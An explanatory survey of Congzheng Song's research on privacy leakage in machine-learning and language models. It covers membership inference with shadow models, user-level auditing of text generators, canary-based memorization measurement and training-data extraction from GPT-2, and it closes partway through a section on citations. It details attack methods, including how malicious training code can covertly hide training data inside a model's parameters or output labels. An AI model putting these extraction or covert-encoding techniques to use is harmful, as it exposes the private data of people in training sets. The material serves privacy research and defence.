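# Congzheng Song's influence on research into memorization and training-data extraction in language models

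## Congzheng Song's papers and the idea of membership inference

Congzheng Song is a computer scientist who studies privacy in machine learning. Between 2017 and 2020, as a doctoral student at Cornell, Song co-wrote a series of papers on how much a machine-learning model reveals about its training data, the examples it learns from. These examples may include shopping histories, hospital records or private messages, and outsiders who can use the finished model can sometimes work out whose records they were. Language models raise the same concern because they learn from very large amounts of text that people wrote. Researchers study it by measuring memorization, the details a model retains from particular training texts, and by attempting training-data extraction, the recovery of those texts from the model.

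### Career and papers

Song earned an undergraduate degree at Emory University and a PhD at Cornell Tech under the security researcher Vitaly Shmatikov, and interned at Google Brain in fall 2019. Song then moved to Apple to work on private federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a central server. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), with Song as third author, describes one such system for a model that selects apps. The newest paper in *Congzheng Song*, Song's entry in the computer-science bibliography DBLP, is a 2025 paper by Song and Xinyu Tang on fine-tuning language models within a phone's limited memory. Apple (2026) included that paper in the recap of its workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning and named Song among the workshop's contributors.

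Song's website lists papers, code, slides and talks but no interviews or policy statements, so the papers are the best guide to Song's views. Two other researchers in the field share the surname. Dawn Song co-wrote two well-known papers on memorization and extraction in language models, both led by Nicholas Carlini, and DBLP lists neither under Congzheng Song. Liwei Song has written on membership inference.

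The first of Congzheng Song's papers on leakage began with three other people. When Shokri, Stronati and Shmatikov (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, posted their draft, they credited Song only with one figure and the analysis behind it. Song was the third of four authors when the paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2017. It won the Caspar Bowden Award, a prize for research on privacy technology, the next year. Six more papers followed:

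- Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, showed how a supplier of training code can hide training data inside a model.
- Luca Melis, Song, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Shmatikov (2019), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, inferred facts about people's data from the updates they share during joint training. Melis and Song contributed equally.
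- Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, tested whether one person's texts had helped to train a language model.
- Song and Shmatikov (2020), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that models pick up sensitive attributes their task does not call for.
- Song and Reza Shokri (2020), in *Membership Encoding for Deep Learning*, trained models to carry a deliberate mark of which chosen records were in the training data.
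- Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered words of a text from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

### What counts as a leak

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It can do harm even when the attacker already holds the whole record. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

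Shokri and colleagues chose this question because broader definitions of a privacy breach include inferences that a model's owner can't prevent. Suppose a model learns a true correlation between people's visible traits and their genes. Anyone can then use the correlation to guess a stranger's genes, whether or not the stranger's data was used to train the model. So they asked what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Geneticists had faced a similar problem earlier, when Homer and colleagues showed how to detect one person's genome in a pool using the pool's published statistics.

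Song's figure in the draft helped distinguish membership inference from model inversion, an older attack that constructs an input that a model assigns strongly to one class. On an image classifier with classes such as "truck" and "cat", model inversion produced blurry images. The best vaguely resembled an average of the class, and none matched a training picture.

A model overfits when it does clearly better on its training data than on new data, and the size of the gap measures the overfitting. An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its parameters, the internal numbers learned during training.

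A membership test usually gives each record a score and flags those above a cut-off as members. A lower cut-off catches more members (a higher true-positive rate) but also flags more non-members (a higher false-positive rate). In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every cut-off, which gives a ROC curve. The area under that curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

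Differential privacy is the main defence that comes with a proof. It puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the resulting model. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record. In the basic version, training is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

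With ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 percent. A membership test that uses only the model therefore has a true-positive rate at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. A small ε can also reduce the model's accuracy considerably.

### How the 2017 attack works

Shokri and colleagues assumed black-box access, in which the attacker submits a record and gets back a prediction vector, which gives a probability for each class. Models tend to be more certain about records from their training data, but how much more varies from model to model, and the attacker does not know in advance what the difference looks like for the target model. Shokri and colleagues therefore built imitations of the target model and studied the difference in those.

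1. The attacker trains several shadow models on data of the attacker's own choosing. If the target came from a cloud service, the attacker uses the same service and need not know which algorithm runs inside it.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records from outside its training set, and labels the outputs "member" or "non-member".
3. The attacker trains a classifier on these labelled outputs, with a separate one for each class of the target.
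4. The attacker submits the record in question to the target and passes the resulting vector to the classifier, which gives the verdict.

The method needs shadow training data that resembles the target's, which an attacker can get in three ways. The attacker might have a noisy version of similar real data. An attacker who knows only how common each feature is in the population can draw each feature separately at those rates. An attacker with neither can search for data by querying the target. The search starts from a random record, changes some features, and keeps the change if the target's confidence in the desired class rises. When many changes in a row fail, it makes smaller ones. In the experiments, the search took an average of 156 queries per synthetic record.

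In a small example with invented numbers, a target model sorts shoppers into purchase styles. The attacker has trained one shadow model on shoppers A, B and C, leaving out D, E and F. For simplicity, the attacker looks only at the shadow model's confidence in the correct style.

| Shopper | In the shadow model's training data? | Confidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.98 |
| B | yes | 0.95 |
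| C | yes | 0.88 |
| D | no | 0.91 |
| E | no | 0.70 |
| F | no | 0.55 |

A cut-off of 0.80 flags A, B, C and D. These include every member, so recall, the share of members found, is 100 percent. Three of the four are members, so precision is 75 percent. A cut-off of 0.93 flags no non-members but misses C. The member scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member (the exception is C and D), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

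The attacker then applies the 0.80 cut-off to the target model. The model returns 0.97 for one shopper, so the attacker concludes that this shopper's record was in the training data. The attacker concludes the same about a second shopper, who scores 0.90, but is wrong, because that score only reflects the shopper's very ordinary habits. The real attack has more information than this, since it uses the whole prediction vector.

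### Results on Google's and Amazon's services

Each record in the main test listed which of 600 products a shopper had bought, and the target models learned from 10,000 records to sort shoppers into 100 purchase styles. Shokri and colleagues built the targets with two commercial services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, and trained 20 shadow models. Half of the records used to test the attack came from the target's training data. The attack's median precision across classes was 94 percent against Google's model and 74 percent against Amazon's in its default setting, with recall close to 100 percent for both.

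The even split between members and non-members makes these figures look better. Across all classes, the attack on the Google model had a precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.994, so it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of non-members as members. If only one record in a hundred were a member, the same attack would flag about seven non-members for every member it found, and its precision would drop to about 0.13.

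With data synthesized from the target alone, precision stayed at about 0.90, but recall fell to 0.53, so the attack missed nearly half the members. It also failed on classes with few training records, because the search could not find typical examples. Noise in the shadow data hurt the attack less. On a dataset of places people had visited, replacing a tenth of the features with random values lowered precision only from 0.678 to 0.666.

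Overfitting explained much of the leakage. The table gives results for models from Google's service.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| Purchases (2) | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 |
| Texas hospital stays (100) | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
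| Purchases (20) | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| Locations (30) | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
| Purchases (100) | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |

The attack does no better than random guessing when the gap is close to zero. But the location model and the 100-class purchase model overfit by nearly the same amount, and the attack is far more precise on the purchase model. Amazon's default model for the same purchase task had a larger gap than Google's, at 0.473, but leaked less. Shokri and colleagues concluded that overfitting is only one cause of leakage, and that the type and structure of the model and the number of classes also matter. A model with more classes has to retain more about its data, and it outputs more numbers that the attacker can use. These results left open how much a model with hardly any overfitting could still leak, which later became a central question for large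 language models.

They tested defences on a neural network they had trained themselves, with mixed results. Hiding all the probabilities and returning only the top label cut the attack's accuracy on the purchase data from 92 to 66 percent. The attack still had some success because the model mislabels members and non-members differently. Moderate regularization, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy to 77 percent and raised the model's own test accuracy from 66 to 72 percent. A heavier penalty nearly stopped the attack, cutting its accuracy to 53 percent, but left the model slightly less accurate than it had been with no defence.

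### Citations and influence

Rankless' *Congzheng Song*, a 2025 profile based on the open database OpenAlex, lists 13 papers with a total of about 2,800 citations. Scinapse, another index, gives an undated count of 120 for the embedding paper by Song and Raghunathan. The two figures can't be compared directly because indexes cover different sets of publications. Indexes also contain mistakes, such as Rankless' attribution to Song of an article in the journal *Vacuum* that is not in Song's own list and is probably by someone with the same name.

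Even an accurate citation count would be a poor measure of influence, because it counts a passing mention the same as a citation for a method the paper uses. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Liwei Song and colleagues, cites the 2017 attack in both ways. It first cites the attack as one of six references for a one-sentence definition. Later, it credits the attack with introducing shadow training, describes the steps, and follows them in some of the experiments. Only the later passage shows what the 2019 paper took from the earlier work. The 2017 paper also has four authors, and a citation doesn't show how much each contributed.

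Better evidence comes from citations that state what the earlier work contributed, from later researchers using its methods, and from others retesting its findings, whether or not the findings hold up. Later researchers' use of shadow training is easy to show. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) lists it as the method in many entries of a table of attacks. Carlini and colleagues also use shadow models in their attack LiRA. They train many models on random subsets of the data, so that each example is in the training set of some models but not others. For each example, they fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained on it and another to the scores from the rest, then check which curve better fits the target model's score. On a standard set of small images, with a cut-off that wrongly flags one non-member in 10,000, LiRA identified 1.5 percent of members,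 150 times the rate of guessing. The most exposed examples were mostly outliers, such as odd or mislabelled pictures.

The classifier in the final step of the 2017 attack has held up less well in later tests. Samuel Yeom and colleagues instead flagged any record on which the target model was very confident. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* reports that this simpler test came close to the accuracy of a neural network classifier built by shadow training, and uses it in most of its experiments. LiRA keeps the shadow models but replaces the trained network with a comparison of two curves.

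## Auditing a text model to learn whether someone's data trained it

The 2017 attack needed a model that returns probabilities, and it worked best on overfitted models. Phone keyboards and translation services usually show only words, and their models may do about as well on new text as on their training text. In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (2019), Song and Shmatikov adapted membership inference to these conditions. They also gave it a new purpose, helping people find out whether a company had trained a model on their messages or comments without permission.

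Their method, a form of user-level auditing, tests whether any of a person's texts were used to train the model, whereas the 2017 attack tested a single record. A person's texts contain thousands of words, so the auditor can combine many weak clues.

### How the audit works

The auditor has black-box access to the target model and a sample of the person's writing.

1. The auditor collects texts by other people and trains several shadow models on them, leaving some of those people out of each one.
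2. The auditor queries each shadow model with these people's sentences. At every position, the auditor finds the word that the person really wrote and notes its rank in the model's list of candidates, where rank 1 is the likeliest word.
3. For each person, the auditor counts how many ranks fall into each of a fixed set of ranges. The result is a histogram.
4. The auditor labels each histogram "member" or "non-member" and trains a classifier on them.
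5. The auditor queries the target model with the sentences of the person in question, builds a histogram in the same way and passes it to the classifier.

Song and Shmatikov illustrate the second step with a model that translates "I love you" into "Je t'aime". The model might rank "Je" second among all possible first words and "t'aime" 213th among all possible second words. The auditor then adds 2 and 213 to the person's set of ranks. If each range covered 100 ranks, 2 would fall in the first range and 213 in the third.

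The shadow models don't have to be trained on text that resembles the target model's training data. Song and Shmatikov used shadow models trained on Wikipedia to imitate a model trained on Reddit comments, and shadow models trained on technical-support chats to imitate one trained on film dialogue. When the Reddit model output its top 500 words, using Wikipedia for the shadow models lowered the audit's recall from 0.97 to 0.82 but left the AUC at 0.99.

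### Why rare words reveal the training data

The models ranked rarer words much higher in sentences from the training data than in new ones. The usual check for overfitting, which compares accuracy on training text and new text, did not reveal this in the Reddit model. That model predicted the next word correctly 18.4 percent of the time on its training text and 20.6 percent of the time on new text. Common words dominate these figures because the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary made up between 87 and 93 percent of the text in the three training sets. The models gave those words nearly the same probabilities in training sentences and new ones.

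Suppose someone once wrote "my grandmother's marmalade" on Reddit. A model trained on other people's comments might rank "marmalade" 3,000th after "grandmother's", and a model trained on this comment might rank it 400th (both numbers are invented). Both models would still predict a more common word, so their accuracy would be the same, but the person's histogram of word ranks would change.

Accuracy can miss overfitting here. Song and Shmatikov also reported perplexity, which is based on the probability the model gave to every true word and is lower for a better fit. The translation model's perplexity was 6.4 on training text and 10.3 on new text, so anyone who could see the probabilities could detect some overfitting.

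To look for memorization inside the models, they switched off random fractions of the internal units. Accuracy fell faster on less frequent words than on the most frequent tenth of words. They took this as evidence that the models learn general patterns for common words but memorize sequences that contain rare ones.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use a similar signal in models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. They look only at positions where the model's top guess is wrong and compare the probabilities there with those of the same model before fine-tuning. With a cut-off that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand, they caught 14.0 percent of members, against 1.8 percent for earlier methods. Their method closely resembles the rare-word finding,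 but this does not establish that they took the idea from Song and Shmatikov.

### What the audit could and could not detect

In the main tests, Song and Shmatikov trained each one-layer target model on texts from 300 people. They trained ten shadow models for each task and tested the audit on those 300 people and 300 others whose texts were not in the training data. When the target ranked all 5,000 words in its vocabulary, the audit classified every person correctly. When the auditor chose the sentences with the rarest words, a single query gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the task, and eight queries gave almost perfect results.

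Performance depended heavily on how many words the service showed. The table gives the AUC.

| Words shown | Reddit comments | English–French translation | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.785 | 0.618 |
| 50 | 0.648 | 0.973 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.788 | 0.981 | 0.714 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.975 |

A phone keyboard that suggests three words would give an auditor very little information. Translation models leak more, probably because the source sentence limits what the next word can be.

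The audit also became less reliable as the number of people in the training data grew. On Reddit data, every measure stayed at or above 0.95 with fewer than 1,000 users. With 4,000 users, the AUC was still around 0.9, but precision had dropped below 0.8. Performance clearly fell with 10,000 users.

The audit failed against a model trained with user-level differential privacy, which limits how much all of one person's data can change the model. Scores were close to 0.5. This protection substantially reduced accuracy. The protected model, trained on data from 5,000 users, predicted 15 percent of words correctly, while an unprotected model trained on data from only 100 users predicted 20 percent.

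The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) cites Song and Shmatikov's audit for showing that membership inference can work without confidence values. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues name the pair as the first to train a set of reference models (also called shadow models) to measure privacy in language models, but add that results from such small models do not carry over to today's.

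### Two predictions about larger models

Song and Shmatikov expected their audit to fail on models trained on the data of tens or hundreds of thousands of people. They also expected deeper models to memorize more, which would make auditing easier.

The prediction about user numbers has held up well, and partly for a reason they did not give. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, credit them with the first user-level attack on text-generating models but point out that nobody can afford to train many shadow copies of a large one. Kandpal and colleagues instead use a single reference model, typically the target as it was before fine-tuning. For *m* texts by one person, they compute

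*T* = (1/*m*) · Σ log [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *p*₀(*x*ᵢ)],

where *p* is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to text *x*ᵢ and *p*₀ is the reference model's. A high average suggests that the person's writing was in the fine-tuning data. The texts can be new ones, so the auditor need not know which messages the company used.

They also showed mathematically why a person's data is harder to detect when more people contribute to the training set. In an idealized case where both models fit their data perfectly, the expected score is at most the person's share of the training data multiplied by a measure of how much that person's writing differs from everyone else's. The experiments fit this formula, with an AUC of 0.88 on emails from 136 Enron employees, 0.66 on news articles from 2,839 websites and 0.56 on comments by 5,194 Reddit users. The number of users does not explain the whole drop, because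 the collections also differ in how distinctive the writing is. Emails, for example, contain names and signatures. The results are also not directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because Song and Shmatikov queried the models with the training texts themselves.

The evidence on bigger models is mixed. Kandpal and colleagues got almost the same AUC, about 0.65, on models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five record-level attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Success rose slightly with size, with the best attack's AUC on the whole collection going from 0.511 on the smallest model to 0.558 on the largest.

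Those five attacks save computation by not training shadow models, so they might have been too weak. To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion parameters and ran LiRA, which does use shadow models. Under typical training conditions, in which a larger model gets proportionally more text and trains on it once, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. But when they kept the amount of text fixed, the attack worked better on larger models.

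Song and Shmatikov were right about added capacity if the training data stays the same, but developers usually enlarge both together. Repeated passes through the data matter at least as much. Hayes and colleagues raised the AUC on one model from 0.573 to 0.797 by training for ten passes instead of one. Song and Shmatikov had trained their models for 30 passes, which helps explain why their audit did so well. None of these later experiments separates the effect of depth from that of overall size.

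Auditing is also harder because different texts share wording. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia passages left out of the Pile's training set still appeared in that set. A model can therefore have trained on much of a passage's wording even if the passage itself was not in its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still lists this overlap among the obstacles to membership inference, along with the lack of suitable data for shadow models.

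### Test sets that inflate the results

Several studies had reported much better results on large models, with AUCs of 0.7 or more. Many of them took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. This guarantees that the model did not train on the non-members, but those texts also mention later events and use newer terms. An attack can therefore separate the two groups by detecting a text's date, even if it cannot detect membership.

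Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, demonstrated the flaw with a benchmark of Wikipedia text. They replaced its members, the older passages that the model had trained on, with other old passages that it had never trained on. A leading attack still labelled the old passages as members, with an AUC of 0.7. When they compared members and non-members from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5. Duan and colleagues measured the effect on their largest model, where using newer non-members raised the best attack's AUC on Wikipedia from 0.579 to 0.796. Differences in topic between members and non-members can also inflate the AUC.

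The 2019 audit does not have this problem because Song and Shmatikov drew members and non-members at random from the same collections, and all the Reddit comments came from November 2017.

### Whether an audit can prove that a company used someone's data

Anyone who uses a test to accuse a company of training on their text needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag the text if the company had trained the same model without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can measure this rate for a commercial model. Doing so would mean retraining the model without the text, perhaps many times, and outsiders have neither the training data nor the money.

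Testing the attack on other texts that the model never trained on does not reliably show its false-positive rate for the text in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that the attack would flag on half of all models trained without it, while it would flag none of the comparison texts on any of those models. The comparison would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, but the real rate for this text is 50 percent. Rezaei and Liu had earlier shown in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that attacks often flag data that a model never trained on but that closely resembles its training data. A company could use this related weakness in court to discredit an auditor.

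One reply is to test many texts at once. Maini and colleagues propose dataset inference, in which an author supplies published texts and comparable unpublished ones, such as drafts. A simple model learns from half of each set which membership scores separate the two. A statistical test then checks whether the scores also differ on the other half. With about 1,000 passages, the method told training text from unused text in every part of the Pile, at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, and gave no false positives when both sets were unused. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise conclude that membership inference works on large language models only when it combines many documents. This supports Song and Shmatikov's decision to pool a person's texts.

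However, dataset inference needs the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error that many services hide. Maini and colleagues therefore assume that a court or other trusted party would obtain access. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers a version that needs only the model's outputs, but this version can fail if the company trained on less than half of the texts.

Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it has learned from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about them. The comparison would then wrongly suggest that the company had trained the model on the books. This objection is strongest for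 famous works and much weaker for private messages that nobody quotes, although a private person may find it harder to supply 1,000 passages.

### Marks planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from marks that an author plants before publication. The author picks a string at random from a large set of candidates and hides it in the text, for example in the invisible code of a web page. Later, the author checks how the model ranks that string against the other candidates. Because the choice was random, if the company did not train on the page, the string has at most a *k*/*N* chance of ranking in the top *k* of *N* candidates. For the top ten of 1,000 candidates, that is at most 1 percent. The author needs no shadow models or knowledge of the other training data.

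The calculation fails if people copy the string elsewhere, and a company may strip out hidden text before training. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) points out that marks also can't help with data that has already leaked. An after-the-fact audit is still the only kind available for comments and messages that people have already posted.

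Congzheng Song had worked on planted membership signals before this debate, but in his work the supplier of the training code plants them. In *Robust Membership Encoding*, the 2019 preprint of their 2020 paper, Song and Shokri assume that this supplier wants the finished model to reveal which of some chosen records it learned from. The code trains a second network alongside the model to tell the chosen records from the rest using a secret key, and rewards the model for making the two groups easy to tell apart. On hospital data, they encoded 10,000 records, a fifth of the training set, and later identified them with 97 percent precision, with no change in the model's accuracy. On small images, the signal survived the removal of the picture's center.

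Song and Shokri describe two uses for their membership signal. A dishonest supplier could mark the records of patients with HIV and look them up once the model is public, or a model's owner could use the signal as a watermark to prove ownership. Neither use helps someone who suspects a company of taking their data, because the signal exists only if the person in charge of training puts it there. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the data's author controls the mark and the company need not cooperate. Both approaches deliberately make membership detectable, but this similarity is not evidence that the later work grew out of Song and Shokri's.

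### Data-protection law

Song and Shmatikov hoped their audit would help enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which gives people the right to know how organizations process their data. In *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, Neel and Chang (2023) note that the GDPR does not explicitly address AI but that many of its provisions can apply to it, including the right to have personal data erased. People can hardly use that right against a model if they don't know it was trained on their data.

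The audit can give reason to suspect a company of training on someone's data, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it didn't. When Song and Shmatikov machine-translated Reddit comments into Japanese and back, the classifier recognized at most 17 percent of the users whose data had trained the model, so a company that paraphrased its training data could easily pass.

European regulators have since placed more of the burden on developers. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The Board expects developers to document why their model meets this standard and lists membership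 inference among the attacks they can test against. This shows that the concept has reached regulators, but does not by itself show that Song's papers brought it to them.

A developer can test far more reliably than an outsider, because it knows what is in the training data and can hold back some people's texts at random for comparison. But some individuals could be at greater risk than a low average score suggests. Kandpal and colleagues inserted one shared phrase of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) into all the comments of some Reddit users, and the AUC for those users rose from 0.56 to 0.65. An email signature could expose its owner in the same way.

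## From planted secrets to extracting training text from language models

Membership inference and user-level auditing need a text to test, while training-data extraction can recover text that the attacker has never seen. Song first worked on recovering training data in 2017, in a setting where the attacker had written the training code, which made the task much easier.

### Data hidden by malicious training code

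In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) considered a company that trains a model on private data with someone else's software. The supplier never sees the data, and the software runs in an environment that cannot send anything out, so data can leave only inside the trained model. The company checks that the model is accurate, then publishes it or lets customers query it.

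If the company publishes the parameters, the supplier has white-box access and can use any of three encodings.

- **Low-order bits.** The code trains the model normally, then overwrites the least significant bits of each parameter with compressed training data. This is like changing the last digits of a long decimal.
- **Correlated values.** During training, the code rewards the model for parameters that rise and fall with the secret values, such as the brightness of successive pixels in a photograph.
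- **Signs.** The code pushes each parameter to be positive where the secret has a 1 and negative where it has a 0.

The last two add a term to the training objective, which a customer who read the code could mistake for ordinary regularization. The first holds the most data. One text classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, had 2.6 million 32-bit parameters, and the code could overwrite 22 bits of each without a noticeable loss of accuracy. That gave about 57 million bits, enough to hold 70 percent of a training set of about 10,000 documents. The supplier could read the stored data back without errors. Accuracy went from 80.58 to 80.60 percent in one version of the classifier and from 80.51 to 80.40 percent in another.

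With black-box access, the supplier sees only the label that the model gives to each input. For this case, Song and colleagues had the code add synthetic inputs to the training data, with labels that encode the secret. A model with *c* classes can carry ⌊log₂ *c*⌋ bits per input, so ten classes allow three bits. To hide the bits 101 (binary for 5), the code labels a meaningless synthetic image as class 5. The model learns this label along with its real task. The supplier later regenerates the image, submits it and reads the bits from the predicted label. In their ten-class experiment, Song and colleagues were more cautious and used two inputs for every four bits.

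A model that classifies faces by gender has two classes, so it leaks one bit per query. Song and colleagues reduced each training photograph to 2,500 gray pixels with 16 levels of brightness. Each pixel took four bits, so each face took 10,000 synthetic inputs. They recovered 17 recognizable faces with 170,000 inputs. The classifier's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, to 96.94 percent.

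The attack works because large models have more capacity than their task requires. Smaller networks did about as well as larger ones on the real task but reproduced the hidden labels less accurately. The results showed that a model can hold a great deal of its training data without the usual accuracy checks revealing it, but not that this happens when nobody has tampered with the training. Song and colleagues wrote at the time that ordinary deep networks "are not known to leak any specific training information".

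### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that ordinary training can leak such information too. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When they entered the sentence up to the first few digits, the model completed the number. They called this unintended memorization, because a random number does not help a model predict financial news.

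To measure it, they plant canaries, random sequences in a fixed format, and compare each canary with all the others they could have planted. They list every candidate from the likeliest to the least likely according to the trained model and find the canary's rank. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

In one experiment, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The trained model ranked the canary first, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the exposure was 29.9, the maximum. The runner-up, 281265117, differs by one digit, and the model gave it a probability about 15 times lower. If the canary had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9. A number the model had never trained on would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1.

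A model may not produce a secret by chance even when the secret's exposure is high. After "The random number is", the most likely next digit was 0, although the canary's number begins with 2. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search that follows the most likely partial sequences first. It found a fully memorized canary in about 100,000 queries, compared with the billion needed to try every candidate. In their tests, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

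Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. Employees of the energy company Enron had sent each other credit card and Social Security numbers in emails that a US regulator later made public. Carlini and colleagues trained a separate model on the emails of each employee who had sent such a number. They extracted three of the ten numbers they list, two credit card numbers and one Social Security number. The Social Security number had an exposure of 32, but they could not extract a card number with an exposure of 36 because there are far more possible card numbers to search.

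These results changed the explanation of leakage that the 2017 membership attack had suggested. In one experiment, a canary's exposure peaked on the tenth pass through the data, which was also when the model did best on new text. The model was therefore memorizing while it was still learning useful patterns, before further training began to do harm. Regularization had weakened the membership attack, but three standard forms of it did not stop canaries from being extracted. Differential privacy did, and the most accurate protected model had a test loss about 10 percent higher than the unprotected one.

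Memorization depends heavily on the amount of other training data. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by training it on about a billion sequences. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for extraction.

Carlini and colleagues cite Song's planted-data paper as a contrast, writing that the leaks they study occur "even when there is not an attacker present intentionally causing a back-door". They credit the earlier work with very powerful attacks but do not reuse its encodings. *The Secret Sharer* first appeared in early 2018, before Song and Shmatikov posted a preprint of their audit that November. The 2019 revision of *The Secret Sharer* cites that preprint, so influence could run in both directions, but the audit cannot have been the starting point for canaries.

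### Extracting text from GPT-2

Canary tests require someone to know the format of the secret. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues dropped this requirement. They attacked GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Many researchers expected such models to be safe because they hardly overfit. GPT-2's loss was only about 10 percent lower on its training text than on new text.

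The attack had three steps.

1. **Generate.** They had GPT-2 write 200,000 passages by each of three methods, for example by giving it the first few tokens of a web page to continue.
2. **Filter.** They ranked the passages by six measures of how likely each was to be memorized, and picked 100 from near the top of each of the 18 resulting lists.
3. **Verify.** They searched the web for these 1,800 passages, and OpenAI checked them against the original training data.

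The filter is a membership test, and its simplest version picks the passages to which GPT-2 gives the highest probability. This works badly because language models also give high probability to repetitive text, such as one phrase over and over. Most of the other measures correct for this by comparing GPT-2 with something else. One uses zlib, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text to a very small size. A passage is a good candidate for memorization if GPT-2 gives it high probability but zlib cannot compress it much. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the simple filter found 9 memorized passages in 100 and the zlib comparison found 59. When GPT-2 continued web text, the figures were 39 and 67.

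Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained memorized text. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories, and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private people. Some of the text came from a single document, including a string of 87 random characters that had appeared ten times in one web page and nowhere else.

Carlini and colleagues studied the effect of repetition using a page that listed Reddit links, some of them hundreds of times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link they tested that appeared at least 33 times, but neither of the two that appeared 17 times. The smallest version, with about a tenth as many parameters, reproduced none of the links unaided, and only the one that appeared 359 times when given the first six characters of each link's random code.

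The 604 passages are a minimum, because Carlini and colleagues checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 they had generated and because the amount of memorized text GPT-2 reproduces depends on the prompt. It continued pi correctly to 25 digits when given "3.14159" and to 799 digits when given "pi is 3.14159".

### What the GPT-2 paper took from Song

Carlini and colleagues cite three of Congzheng Song's papers, as references 65, 66 and 67, for different purposes.

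"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" cites the 2017 membership inference attack as reference 65. The attack matters most at the filtering step, where, in the paper's words, the problem of extraction "reduces to one of membership inference" once the samples have been generated. The filter addresses the same question as the 2017 paper but doesn't use its method of shadow models and a trained classifier.

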